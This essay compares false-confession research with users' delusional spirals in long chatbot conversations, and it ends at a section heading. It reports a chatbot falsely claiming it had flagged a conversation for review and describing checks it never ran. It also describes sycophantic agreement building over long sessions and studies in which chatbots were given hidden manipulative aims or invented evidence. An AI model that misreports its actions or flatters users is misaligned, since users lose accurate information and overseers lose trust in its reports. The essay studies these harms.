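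They ran the experiment twice, with 154 and 486 students. In the combined results, the interrogation group worked on the anagrams for an average of 8.5 minutes, the group with only the extra questions for 10.0 minutes, and the third group for 10.9. The difference between the interrogation group and the third group was statistically significant, but the effect of long questioning alone was not. In the second experiment, some students did the anagrams before the interview, to tire them, but they admitted to no more misdeeds than the others.

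These results only weakly support the idea that long questioning alone breaks people down. The sessions were far shorter than twelve hours, and giving up on an anagram is very different from confessing to a crime. Still, the results suggest that tedium has a stronger effect when a person also has to keep making a difficult choice. A chatbot user doesn't face that kind of choice, and may not find the conversation tedious either.

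### One night without sleep

The evidence on lost sleep is stronger. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, adapted the computer-crash task for 88 students at Michigan State University. The students did computer tasks in the laboratory and got repeated warnings never to press the Escape key, which could destroy the study's data. A week later they returned at 10 p.m. Half slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms, and half stayed awake all night under supervision. In the morning, each student read a statement about their time in the laboratory, which falsely said that they had pressed Escape during the first visit. The experimenter asked each student to confirm the statement by typing their name, and asked once more if the student refused.

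| | Rested (44 students) | Sleep-deprived (44 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 (18%) | 22 (50%) |
| Signed after one or two requests | 17 (39%) | 30 (68%) |

Frenda and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome under one condition divided by the odds under another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. At the first request, 22 sleep-deprived students signed and 22 refused, so their odds of signing were 1. Among the rested students, 8 signed and 36 refused, so their odds were 0.22. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.5. The sleep-deprived students were a little under three times as likely to sign, not 4.5 times, since 50% of them signed compared with 18% of the rested students. With so few students the estimate is imprecise, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 11.8.

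Students who rated themselves 6 or 7 on a seven-point sleepiness scale also had 4.5 times the odds of signing compared with less sleepy students, regardless of how they had spent the night. This second figure is a correlation, because researchers cannot assign people to feel sleepy. It does not independently confirm the first, since most of the very sleepy students had presumably been kept up all night.

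The assignment to sleep or no sleep was not fully random either, because students chose the night of their stay, though without knowing which nights would be sleepless. Their choices seem unlikely to have produced such a large difference.

The experiment is less informative about belief, because the researchers recorded who signed but not who privately thought the accusation was true. Students were unlikely to have hit the Escape key by accident, since it is in a corner of the keyboard. Signing had no clear consequences, and many who signed may have just wanted to go to bed.

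*Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong and colleagues, 2016) fills part of this gap by testing how readily people absorb misleading information about a past event. Young adults who had gone a night without sleep absorbed more of it than rested ones, as did young adults and teenagers who had been allowed only five hours in bed for seven nights in a row. The second result may be more relevant to chatbot use, because a person who stays up late with a chatbot night after night loses sleep in much the same way. The effect also doesn't depend on wanting to please an accuser or leave an interrogation room.

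### The Gudmundur and Geirfinnur cases

The two Icelandic investigations of the 1970s, named after the men who disappeared, show what happens when the police take isolation to an extreme. Gudjonsson says he knows of no comparable criminal case anywhere. He gives these figures for the six people the courts convicted:

| Suspect | Days in solitary confinement | Hours of police interviews |
|---|---|---|
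| Sævar Ciesielski | 741 | 340 |
| Kristján Vidarsson | 682 | 215 |
| Tryggvi Leifsson | 627 | 124 |
| Gudjón Skarphedinsson | 412 | 160 |
| Erla Bolladóttir | 241 | 120 |
| Albert Skaftason | 88 | 17 |

The hours are minimums, because the police left many interviews out of their records. They took Bolladóttir to a remand prison three times, for about 11 hours in all, before her first recorded interview about Geirfinnur's disappearance.

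These totals are large, but spread evenly over the days in solitary, the recorded hours come to between 12 and 30 minutes a day. The suspects spent nearly all of the remaining time alone. Some of the contact they did have added to the pressure, since investigators arranged between 5 and 20 face-to-face confrontations for each suspect, partly to make their statements agree. An American suspect who confesses after a 16-hour session has been under continuous pressure with little time to think, whereas the Icelandic suspects had too much time to think and nobody outside the investigation to talk to.

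Five of the six suspects developed memory distrust, although the time they spent in interviews varied greatly. If the number of hours were decisive, the outcomes would probably have differed more. But with only six people and so many things happening to them at once, it is impossible to say how much solitary confinement contributed compared with the questioning or their personalities.

### Long hours with a chatbot

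Brooks's 300 hours work out to about 14 hours a day for three weeks. If the figure measures active use, each day's conversation lasted roughly as long as the average false-confession interrogation, and he must have had little time left for sleep or other people. Long use was also typical of the 19 people whose delusional conversations Moore and colleagues studied. Their logs average more than 20,000 messages per person, counting both sides.

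Some cases involve fewer hours a day. Anthony Tan, a technology founder who had written a master's thesis on attachment to AI companions, began discussing philosophy with ChatGPT in September 2024. He came to believe that he was developing a moral theory that would protect humanity from advanced AI, and later that he might be living in a simulation. In December he entered a psychiatric ward. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Tan says he was spending one to two hours a day on these conversations. An ordinary police interrogation lasts about as long, but Tan's conversations continued for months.

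Tan's account includes both isolation and lost sleep. He looked forward to what he calls "our nightly discussions" and came to think of ChatGPT as a friend and colleague. He told his friends that he had a project, and they were supportive, but he withheld the details because he wanted to perfect the ideas before releasing them. His friends therefore had little chance to tell him that something was wrong. Nobody had cut him off from other people, though. He still saw them, and his roommate and a friend persuaded him to go to the hospital.

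Tan hadn't slept for a few days before his breakdown, and people later told him that he had gone two weeks without sleep. Late nights with ChatGPT may have exhausted him enough to weaken his grip on reality. But sleeplessness is also a common early symptom of mania and psychosis, so the illness may have kept him awake, and he may have used the chatbot because he couldn't sleep. Tan says he also had exams coming up, had taken a cannabis edible to help him sleep, and had been through a similar, milder breakdown before. He still thinks that ChatGPT played a central role, because it had been changing his view of the world for months before these other pressures arose.

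The same difficulty affects nearly every report of heavy chatbot use, because a false belief can itself prolong the conversation. A user who thinks he is about to save the world will want to spend a lot of time on it. An interrogation, by contrast, goes on because the suspect does not yet accept the story. In both settings, false beliefs would turn up in the longest conversations even if length had no effect on belief.

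### A four-week trial

Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they decide who does what. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise harmful use.

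Random assignment let the researchers compare types of conversation. After adjusting for time spent, they found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than a free choice of topic did. These comparisons are not purely experimental, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, so adjusting for time removes part of the assignment's effect.

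People who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so it's unclear whether heavy use drew them away from other people or whether something else during the four-week trial, such as a breakup, made them both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT contributed to the small overall drops in loneliness and socializing. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of season as other possible explanations.

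Participants also used ChatGPT far less than the people in the cases that cause concern. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole study. The heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes a day, or about 13 hours in four weeks, which is less than Brooks averaged in a single day. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone came to believe something false, so the trial bears on withdrawal from other people but not directly on delusion.

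### Safeguards in long conversations

A long interrogation wears down the suspect much more than the police, who can work in shifts. In a long chatbot conversation, the chatbot's behavior may change too. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The company was discussing users in distress, but a chatbot's tendency to question a strange belief could weaken in the same way.

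After many hours, most of the chatbot's context consists of what it and the user have already written. If the chatbot has called a user's theory a breakthrough two hundred times, calling it one again is the continuation that best fits the conversation so far. A user who returns to the same conversation on the twentieth day hoping for a sober opinion may therefore be less likely to get one than on the first day. This isn't fatigue, since the chatbot would behave normally again in a new conversation.

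OpenAI has since reported better results in its own tests of long conversations, but the results of *DelusionEval* suggest that the problem persists. Length itself may not be the cause. Long delusional conversations also differ from short ones in content, and a chatbot could be responding to that. A clean test would place the same alarming message after ten ordinary exchanges and after a thousand. If the chatbot handled it well both times, the trouble would lie in the accumulated agreement, and a cap on the number of messages would be a crude remedy.

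### Do more turns change belief more?

If length matters in itself, people's beliefs should keep moving as a conversation goes on. Most studies of persuasion by chatbots can't show this because they measure opinions only before and after. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), participants first rated their agreement with a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for whichever side they didn't favor, usually in four turns, and they rated their agreement again after each one.

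The chatbot changed people's minds compared with conversations on unrelated topics. The researchers sorted 84 participants by how their ratings had moved. For 44 of them, the ratings hardly changed. For the other 40, the ratings shifted a good deal early on, then moved partway back and settled. The sorting method divides people into groups whether or not natural types exist, so these two groups may not reflect real types. Neither group showed a belief that grew with each turn.

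This seems to count against the idea that more conversation produces more belief, but the conversations had only four turns and could last no more than ten minutes. The conspiracy-theory experiments, with four or five participant messages, were about as short. Asking participants for a number after every message may also have made them more careful to stay consistent, and no one asks this of people using a chatbot late at night. The participants also knew that the chatbot was arguing against them, so they had a reason to be on guard that Brooks and Tan did not have.

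Another difference, which may be more important, is that the statement in these experiments stays the same throughout, so once a person has heard the best arguments there isn't much left to respond to. In a spiral, the claim changes. ChatGPT moved Brooks from a promising formula to vulnerabilities in the internet, and then to the fate of the world. Each new claim might produce the pattern that Moore, Goodman and colleagues found, a quick shift in belief that soon levels off. A long conversation could then take someone very far from where he started because it leaves room for more steps, even if his belief in each claim stopped growing after a few messages. This is speculative. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to conversations of different lengths, some on a fixed claim and some on a claim that escalates.

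### Being free to leave

Long questioning is dangerous largely because a suspect in custody can't go home. He confesses to get out, to sleep or to see his family. A chatbot user can close the laptop and do any of these things whenever he likes. The wish to escape is probably the best-supported reason why long interrogations produce confessions, and it has no counterpart in chatbot use.

Lost sleep is different because it can affect people who are free to leave. The students in the Frenda experiment were volunteers, and one left in the middle of the sleepless night after earning enough course credit. The others could have left too, but staying awake still made them much more likely to sign a false confession. If exhaustion makes people more open to suggestion, it should do so whether the police keep them awake or they stay up because they are enjoying themselves.

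Many users in spirals enjoy themselves, at least at first. Tan writes that each session left him "feeling chosen and brilliant." Later, the belief can give them a reason to continue. Brooks thought the fate of the world was in his hands, so although nothing stopped him from leaving, by then it would have seemed irresponsible.

This freedom makes the users' beliefs harder to explain in one respect. Most suspects who come to doubt their innocence believe in it again within hours of the questioning ending, which suggests that the pressure was sustaining their doubt. Brooks and Tan took breaks often. They ate, went out and saw people who knew nothing of the theory, then went back to the chatbot and took up the theory again. Exhaustion may have made them less critical, but it can't fully explain a belief that survived so many interruptions.

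## False evidence and confident claims

A person who still holds a belief after eating, sleeping and seeing friends probably thinks they have a reason for it. In an interrogation, that reason may be a fingerprint match or an eyewitness that the police made up. In a chatbot conversation, it may be a calculation that the chatbot describes but never carried out, which can mislead the person even if nobody intended to deceive them.

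### Why invented proof persuades

Suppose the police tell an innocent man that his fingerprints are on the murder weapon. Either they are lying, or the laboratory has made a mistake, or he held the weapon. If he clearly remembers spending the evening elsewhere, he will pick one of the first two explanations. If he has begun to doubt his memory and assumes that the police wouldn't lie about this, only the possibility of a laboratory error keeps him from concluding that he did it.

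How much the claim should change his mind depends on how often he thinks the police would say it to an innocent person. If he knows that detectives say such things to anyone they suspect, he learns only that they suspect him. If he thinks they would say it to one innocent person in a thousand, hearing it multiplies the odds of his guilt by about a thousand. In the earlier made-up example, having no memory of the crime divided those odds by a thousand, so the two effects would cancel out. But if the police have also persuaded him that half of all killers forget, his missing memory only halves the odds, and they end up five hundred times higher than they began.

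Many suspects don't know that the police can lie about evidence. Zadorov asked his cellmate whether the police could make it up, and was wrongly told that they couldn't. Kassin and colleagues, citing the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Frazier v. Cupp*, point out that American courts seldom find a confession involuntary because of psychological tactics, even deceptive ones. Since 2021, several state legislatures have passed bills to limit the deception of young suspects.

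An honest laboratory error would mislead the suspect as badly as a lie. The officers who told Reilly that he had failed the polygraph may well have believed it. The claim's effect depends on how reliable the listener thinks it is, which makes it easier to compare a detective with software.

### A false witness at the keyboard

In Kassin and Kiechel's original computer-crash experiment, the false evidence was a confederate's claim to have seen the student press the forbidden key. Among the 79 students, this claim raised the share who signed a confession from 48% to 94%.

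To find out which students believed the accusation, the researchers had a second confederate, posing as the next participant, ask each student in private what had happened. They counted a student as believing it if the answer was something like "I hit the wrong button", but not if the student said only that the experimenter had accused them. The experimenter then asked the students to reconstruct how they had hit the key, and some supplied details of an event that never happened.

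| Typing pace and witness | Signed | Believed it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow, false witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

With no witness against them, a third of the slow typists signed a confession, but they were only complying, and none believed they were guilty. When a false witness accused them, nearly half came to believe it. Students rarely invented details unless they had both a witness against them and good reason to be unsure which keys they had pressed.

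That uncertainty seems essential. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant in which experimenters accused 55 students of breaking a lamp. A confederate falsely claimed to have seen some of them do it, but no student in either group confessed. People know whether they have broken a lamp, so the high figures from the crashed-computer experiment apply to acts a person could have done without noticing. They would be a poor guide to what an alert, confident suspect would say about a killing.

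### Doctored videos and promised tests

In *Innocent but Proven Guilty* (2009), Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade used a doctored video as false evidence instead of a witness. Participants gambled on a computer, taking money from a bank when they won and returning it when they lost. The researchers then falsely accused them of taking money after a loss. Some participants watched a recording edited to show them doing it, while others were only told that a recording existed. All of them confessed, and most came to believe they were guilty. Those who watched the recording confessed more readily and believed the accusation more often.

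Editing a video like that took some skill in 2009, but AI tools have made it easy. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab showed 200 people a set of images and later showed them either the same images or versions altered by AI. People who saw AI-generated videos made from altered images had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. Nobody accused these participants of anything, so the effect doesn't depend on pressure.

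False evidence can also work as text. In a dissertation that Catlin and colleagues summarize, false text evidence produced the most confessions, while a photograph did no better than no evidence at all. Another experiment in the dissertation found that repeating the false evidence made it more effective. These findings are relevant to chatbots, which mostly produce repeated claims in text, but a single dissertation is weak support, and its result about photographs is hard to reconcile with Nash and Wade's.

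A subtler tactic is the bluff, in which the interrogator mentions evidence that might incriminate the suspect without claiming to know what it shows. Jennifer Perillo and Saul Kassin found that bluffs increased false confessions in three experiments with 79, 44 and 72 students. Some students said afterward that signing a confession had seemed harmless because they expected the evidence to prove their innocence. Another team found no effect on confessions when it told students that nobody had yet viewed the camera footage of the session.

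Even where the bluff works, it probably produces compliance more than belief, because a suspect who is promised a test can confess while still confident that the result will clear him. Being told that a finished test points to his guilt undermines that confidence. Similarly, a chatbot user might go along with an exciting claim because he assumes that experts will check it later, though no one appears to have studied this.

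### The experiments taken together

Catlin and colleagues pooled 29 experiments that randomly assigned people to different styles of questioning. They used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. For example, if some experiments compare false evidence with plain questions, and others compare plain questions with an information-gathering interview, researchers can combine the two sets to estimate how false evidence compares with the interview.

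Innocent people confronted with false evidence had 2.98 times the odds of confessing as people whom the experimenter simply asked (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 5.59), and 4.47 times the odds as people given information-gathering interviews (1.46 to 13.68). If 20% of innocent people confessed when simply asked, an odds ratio of 2.98 would mean that about 43% confessed when confronted with false evidence.

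False evidence did not even help with the guilty. Compared with information-gathering, it produced fewer true confessions, with an odds ratio of 0.37.

Catlin and colleagues advise caution about these estimates because a statistical check raised concerns about whether the network was consistent. They also warn that studies with striking results may have been more likely to be published. Several experiments found no effect of false evidence. In one of them, police officers did the questioning and none of the 120 innocent men confessed. False evidence also does not stand out much from other accusatory tactics, since a mixed group of these had an odds ratio of 3.12 compared with direct questioning. An earlier meta-analysis, however, had ranked false evidence first.

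The choice of outcome matters more for a comparison with chatbots. Catlin and colleagues counted only whether people confessed. Some experiments also recorded whether participants believed they were guilty, but too few did so to pool the results. The pooled figures therefore describe compliance. The evidence that false proof changes belief comes mainly from a few experiments, such as Kassin and Kiechel's and Nash and Wade's.

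### Checks that nobody ran

If a user asks a chatbot whether his formula passed the test, the chatbot may say it did even if no test took place, because that answer is a plausible continuation of the conversation. ChatGPT made this kind of statement when it told Brooks that it had flagged his conversation for review. The statement resembles the detective's false laboratory match in form. Both are specific, refer to a procedure the listener can't see, and would settle the question if true.

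Users also have better grounds for trusting a chatbot than suspects have for trusting a detective. The detective is openly an opponent, while the chatbot may have spent months correctly explaining tax rules and fixing spreadsheets. Many chatbots can also run code, so some of their reports of tests are true, and users can't tell which from the wording alone. But a user can look things up or ask someone else, which a suspect in an interrogation room can't do. This helps only if he thinks to check and can understand what he finds. A man without advanced mathematics who asks about a new formula has little way to check the answer, much as a student has little way to check which key her little finger touched.

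### Chatbots and false memories

The most direct evidence that a chatbot's false statements can affect memory comes from the robbery experiment described earlier. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Samantha Chan and her colleagues showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of the robbery. One group then went straight to the memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One group answered them in a written survey, another with a chatbot limited to a script, and the third with a generative chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with the answers. The table shows the share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

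| Group | Right away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions beforehand | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The results for the scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ significantly, so there is little sign that being questioned by a chatbot is dangerous in itself. The generative chatbot led to significantly more mistakes than either, apparently because it confirmed people's wrong answers. The gap between its users and the people who were asked no questions shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 in a week, mainly because the group with no questions began to make more mistakes.

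Some of the answers counted as false memories here may reflect trust in the chatbot. After an "AI police chatbot" confirmed that there was a camera where the robbers left their car, a participant might answer yes on the test because they trusted it, without picturing any car. That would still be a false belief, and it is close to what happens when a suspect accepts what the police tell him.

The chatbot in that study repeated errors that the researchers had planted in the questions. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had the chatbot introduce the errors itself. They gave 180 people an article to read and divided them into five groups. Two groups then read an honest or misleading AI summary of the article, two discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the fifth did neither. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false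 memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that each group had 36 people and that the articles covered elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot falsely remembered the most points as being from the article and correctly remembered the fewest. The misleading summary seems to have had a much smaller effect. According to the study's abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. A discussion may give the false points more attention than a summary does, so it is hard to tell how much the back-and-forth itself contributed.

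The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in their accurate memories. This looks like a mild form of memory distrust, and it is the closest any of these experiments comes to the first stage of an internalized confession. But Chan and her colleagues found no such loss of confidence. Both studies came from overlapping teams at the MIT Media Lab, and both used a video or text that meant little to the participants. Neither shows that a chatbot could persuade someone that he had done something he hadn't.

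### Facts, dialogue and disclosure

Most people in spirals have false beliefs about the world rather than false memories, so studies of belief are more relevant to them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of correcting false beliefs, is the best of these for separating the possible causes. It asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, and a chatbot then argued against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average starting rating was about 82. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

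| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Chatbot informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning made a clear difference, and it eliminated most of the effect. Without them, the chatbot relied on analogies, stories and emotional appeals. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

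In the second experiment, with 903 people, the researchers compared the full conversation with a single message written for the participant. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the beliefs of those with low trust still changed by more than ten points.

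The first experiment could only detect differences of at least about six or seven points, so knowing the chatbot's aim may have protected people by an amount too small for it to detect. The instruction not to use evidence removed arguments, sources and precise details together, and any of these could have been the important one.

Still, the weak effect of disclosure is consistent with the interrogation research. Suspects know that the police want a confession, but knowing this doesn't help a suspect who believes the fingerprint match is real, because police who want a confession can also have good evidence. A warning that the evidence itself might be invented would be more useful, but Costello and colleagues did not test one.

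### Manipulative tactics and belief

If evidence causes most of the change in belief, flattery and guilt may matter less than people expect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains 1,035 conversations with GPT-4o, one per participant. In most conditions, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden aim and a set of manipulative tactics. Some aims were harmful, such as making the user depend on the chatbot, and others were meant to benefit the user. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges.

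A harmful aim doubled the odds that participants moved toward the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). But manipulative language did not predict how far they moved. The researchers scored every conversation with four existing systems for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had practically no correlation with the size of the belief change (between -0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a rating of the chatbot's overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

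This doesn't prove that the tactics have no effect. The scores came from a language model, and even two trained annotators chose the same label for only 55% of the turns they checked. Errors like these would hide a real relationship. Shen and colleagues also didn't vary how many facts the chatbot gave, so their results don't show that facts moved people instead. They do suggest that counting a conversation's manipulative phrases doesn't show how much it changed someone. A conversation without flattery may still have changed the user's beliefs a great deal if it was full of wrong information.

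### When the chatbot argues for something false

If people change their minds because a chatbot gives them reasons, and they can't tell good reasons from invented ones, chatbots should be able to spread false beliefs the same way. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans in an expanded version of the earlier experiments in which a chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory. They also checked the chatbots' factual claims with an AI system that searched the web.

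| Chatbot | Belief change when arguing for the theory | Belief change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | -12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | -12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | -11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | -17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | -25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | -18.5 | 82.1% |

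The truth had no consistent advantage in changing the average belief, except when GPT-4o was instructed to be truthful. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, and 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and no more biased.

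Arguing against the theories was more effective in some respects than arguing for them. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and the people it was supposed to convince believed them 14 points less afterward. Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful cut its effect when promoting a theory by about two-thirds, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in about one conversation in seven. Often this was because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory instead.

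However, a chatbot can mislead people with few false statements. Most of GPT-4o's claims in favor of the theories were accurate, and even its most accurate conversations increased belief. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, a practice known as paltering. Across the other models, a higher rate of false claims did not go with greater persuasion. Gemini's claims were false twice as often as Claude's, yet Claude changed people's beliefs more. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison only hints that checking a chatbot's sentences one by one would miss much of the problem in a spiral, where true statements about physics can accompany a worthless theory.

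These experiments are the strongest evidence so far that this feature of interrogation has an effective counterpart in chatbots. They also share its main limit, since the participants had chosen theories they were unsure about. That made them more like a suspect who has already begun to doubt himself than like the students who knew they hadn't broken a lamp. A user who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether his discovery is real may get similarly one-sided reasons without telling it to argue for one side, but these experiments don't show how often that happens.

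The last of the four experiments also measured what people were willing to say separately from what they believed. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, private belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than nine, an increase that could be due to chance. Unlike people who make compliant confessions, who say something they don't believe, many of these participants had apparently moved toward a belief they weren't ready to state in public, so their friends would have had little chance to notice.

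## Sympathy, approval and agreement

Interrogators and chatbots can both present invented evidence, but an interrogator uses it to overturn what the suspect says, while a chatbot usually produces it to support what the user says. This difference is probably the most serious objection to the comparison. If interrogation changes beliefs by contradicting people for hours, a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything should have a very different effect.

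Many interrogators are kind to suspects as well as contradicting them, which weakens the objection. The 631 North American investigators who estimated how long their interrogations last also said they often offer suspects sympathy and moral excuses.

### What a sympathetic detective implies

Kassin and colleagues give an example of minimization from the Reid training manual, in which the detective tells an employee suspected of theft that the company is at fault for paying so little. The detective doesn't say what will happen if the employee confesses. An explicit promise of leniency would be risky, because American courts usually reject confessions that police obtain with one. But listeners tend to fill in what a speaker leaves out. People who read that a burglar "goes to the house" often remember later that he broke in.

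In 1991, Kassin and Karlyn McNall tested whether people hear a promise in minimizing remarks. Participants read one of three versions of a real murder interrogation, in which the detective promised leniency in exchange for a confession, blamed the victim, or did neither. When he blamed the victim, readers expected a lighter sentence than when he did neither, much as if he had made a promise. Later experiments by Timothy Luke and Fabiana Alceste suggest that moral excuses made the crime seem less serious, so readers expected a lighter punishment without thinking anyone had promised it.

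The manual's reply is that suspects who infer a promise are engaging in wishful thinking. That doesn't explain why readers with nothing at stake infer one too.

A disputed case from Wisconsin shows how far a suspect can misjudge the consequences of confessing. A detective told the teenager Brendan Dassey, "It's not your fault," and said that he had done nothing wrong. Shortly after agreeing to confess to murder, Dassey asked if he would be back at school in time for a project, so he plainly didn't understand what he had agreed to. Nobody has proved his confession false, and he was still in prison when Kassin and colleagues wrote about him.

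All of this explains why someone might say he was guilty, but minimization could also make him more likely to believe it. In Gudjonsson's model, it takes more persuasion to make a serious offense seem plausible than a minor one. A man who can't imagine himself as a murderer may find it easier to believe a detective who suggests that he lost his temper or had an accident. No experiment seems to have tested this directly.

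### The 2005 cheating experiment

Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) compared sympathy with an open offer of leniency in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*. They used the original version of the cheating task, in which only half of the students had shared an answer. The experimenter told all of the students that the professor in charge was upset and might consider sharing answers to be cheating, and asked them to sign an admission.

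With some students, the experimenter added sympathy and excuses, such as saying they surely hadn't realized what a big deal it was. The experimenter offered some students a deal in which they would only have to return for another session without credit if they signed, but the professor would come in and handle the matter as he saw fit if they refused. Some students got both tactics and some got neither. The results cover 296 students, half of them guilty.

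| Tactic | Guilty students who signed | Innocent students who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

Sympathy tripled the share of innocent students who signed a confession, and it worked at least as well as the deal. It also made a confession weaker evidence of guilt. About one confession in nine came from an innocent student when neither tactic was used, compared with one in three when both were.

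Innocent students felt more pressure to confess when the experimenter was sympathetic. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the pressure at 5.2 when he used minimization and 3.5 when he didn't. Guilty students reported about the same pressure either way. Perhaps an excuse comforts a guilty person, whereas an innocent one takes it to mean that the questioner has stopped considering whether he did it.

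Each of the eight groups had only about 37 students, so the 6% is two or three people. The innocent students who signed were probably only complying.

### Is friendliness itself the danger?

Kassin and colleagues report, from the meta-analysis of 29 experiments, that innocent people who faced minimization had 2.61 times the odds of confessing compared with those the experimenter simply asked, and 4.00 times the odds compared with those given information-gathering interviews. Both pooled estimates are uncertain. In the published review, Catlin and colleagues found only the second difference statistically significant. That estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 12.5 and is based mostly on indirect comparisons.

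Individual experiments have also produced conflicting results. In one computer-crash study with 219 students, the experimenter told some not to worry because it was just an accident, and told others that the project's data were gone for good. The reassured students were more than four times as likely to confess as the others. But in a dissertation that used the cheating task, excuses made no significant difference.

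Minimization may work better when the interviewer is friendly. Kassin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jonathan Vallano and others, which found minimization especially effective at producing confessions when the interviewer had first built rapport with the person. Catlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers falsely accused 120 people of stealing a gift voucher, and a friendly interviewer got more false confessions than a stern one.

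Other evidence suggests that rapport can be harmless. In *Effects of rapport building on confessions in an experimental paradigm*, experienced Japanese police officers questioned 234 men in a version of the cheating task. Some officers concentrated on building a relationship with the men. None of the innocent men confessed, and rapport produced more confessions from the guilty men than plain questions did. The innocent men had just refused a confederate's request to cheat, so they may have been unusually firm and remembered unusually clearly what they had done. Still, information-gathering interviews generally rely on rapport, and they produce few false confessions.

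The difference may be that minimization offers sympathy for a particular version of events, in which the suspect did it but had an excuse. An interviewer who is equally pleasant whatever the suspect says gives him no reason to prefer one answer.

### Stephen Miller's two questioners

The tapes of Stephen Miller's interrogation in Cardiff show that the officers' approval depended on his answers. Gudjonsson and a colleague sorted the officers' tactics into groups, two of which they called "Mr. Nasty" and "Mr. Nice". The "Mr. Nasty" tactics included shouting at Miller, threatening him, calling him a liar and challenging his account more than 300 times. The "Mr. Nice" tactics included speaking quietly and reassuring him.

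The officers had shouted at Miller when he denied involvement. When he began to give way on the seventh tape, Mr. Nasty handed the questioning over to Mr. Nice, who was calmer. Mr. Nice had the same goal, and he kept asserting that Miller was involved and implying that the police had evidence. The officers also hinted at a reward, in remarks such as "There might be a nice way around this, mightn't there?"

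We can't tell from one case how much the kindness contributed, because it came in the middle of nearly 13 hours of questioning. The hostility before it probably also made it more powerful. A quiet voice is a much greater relief to someone who has been shouted at for hours than to someone at home with a laptop.

### How a chatbot learns to agree

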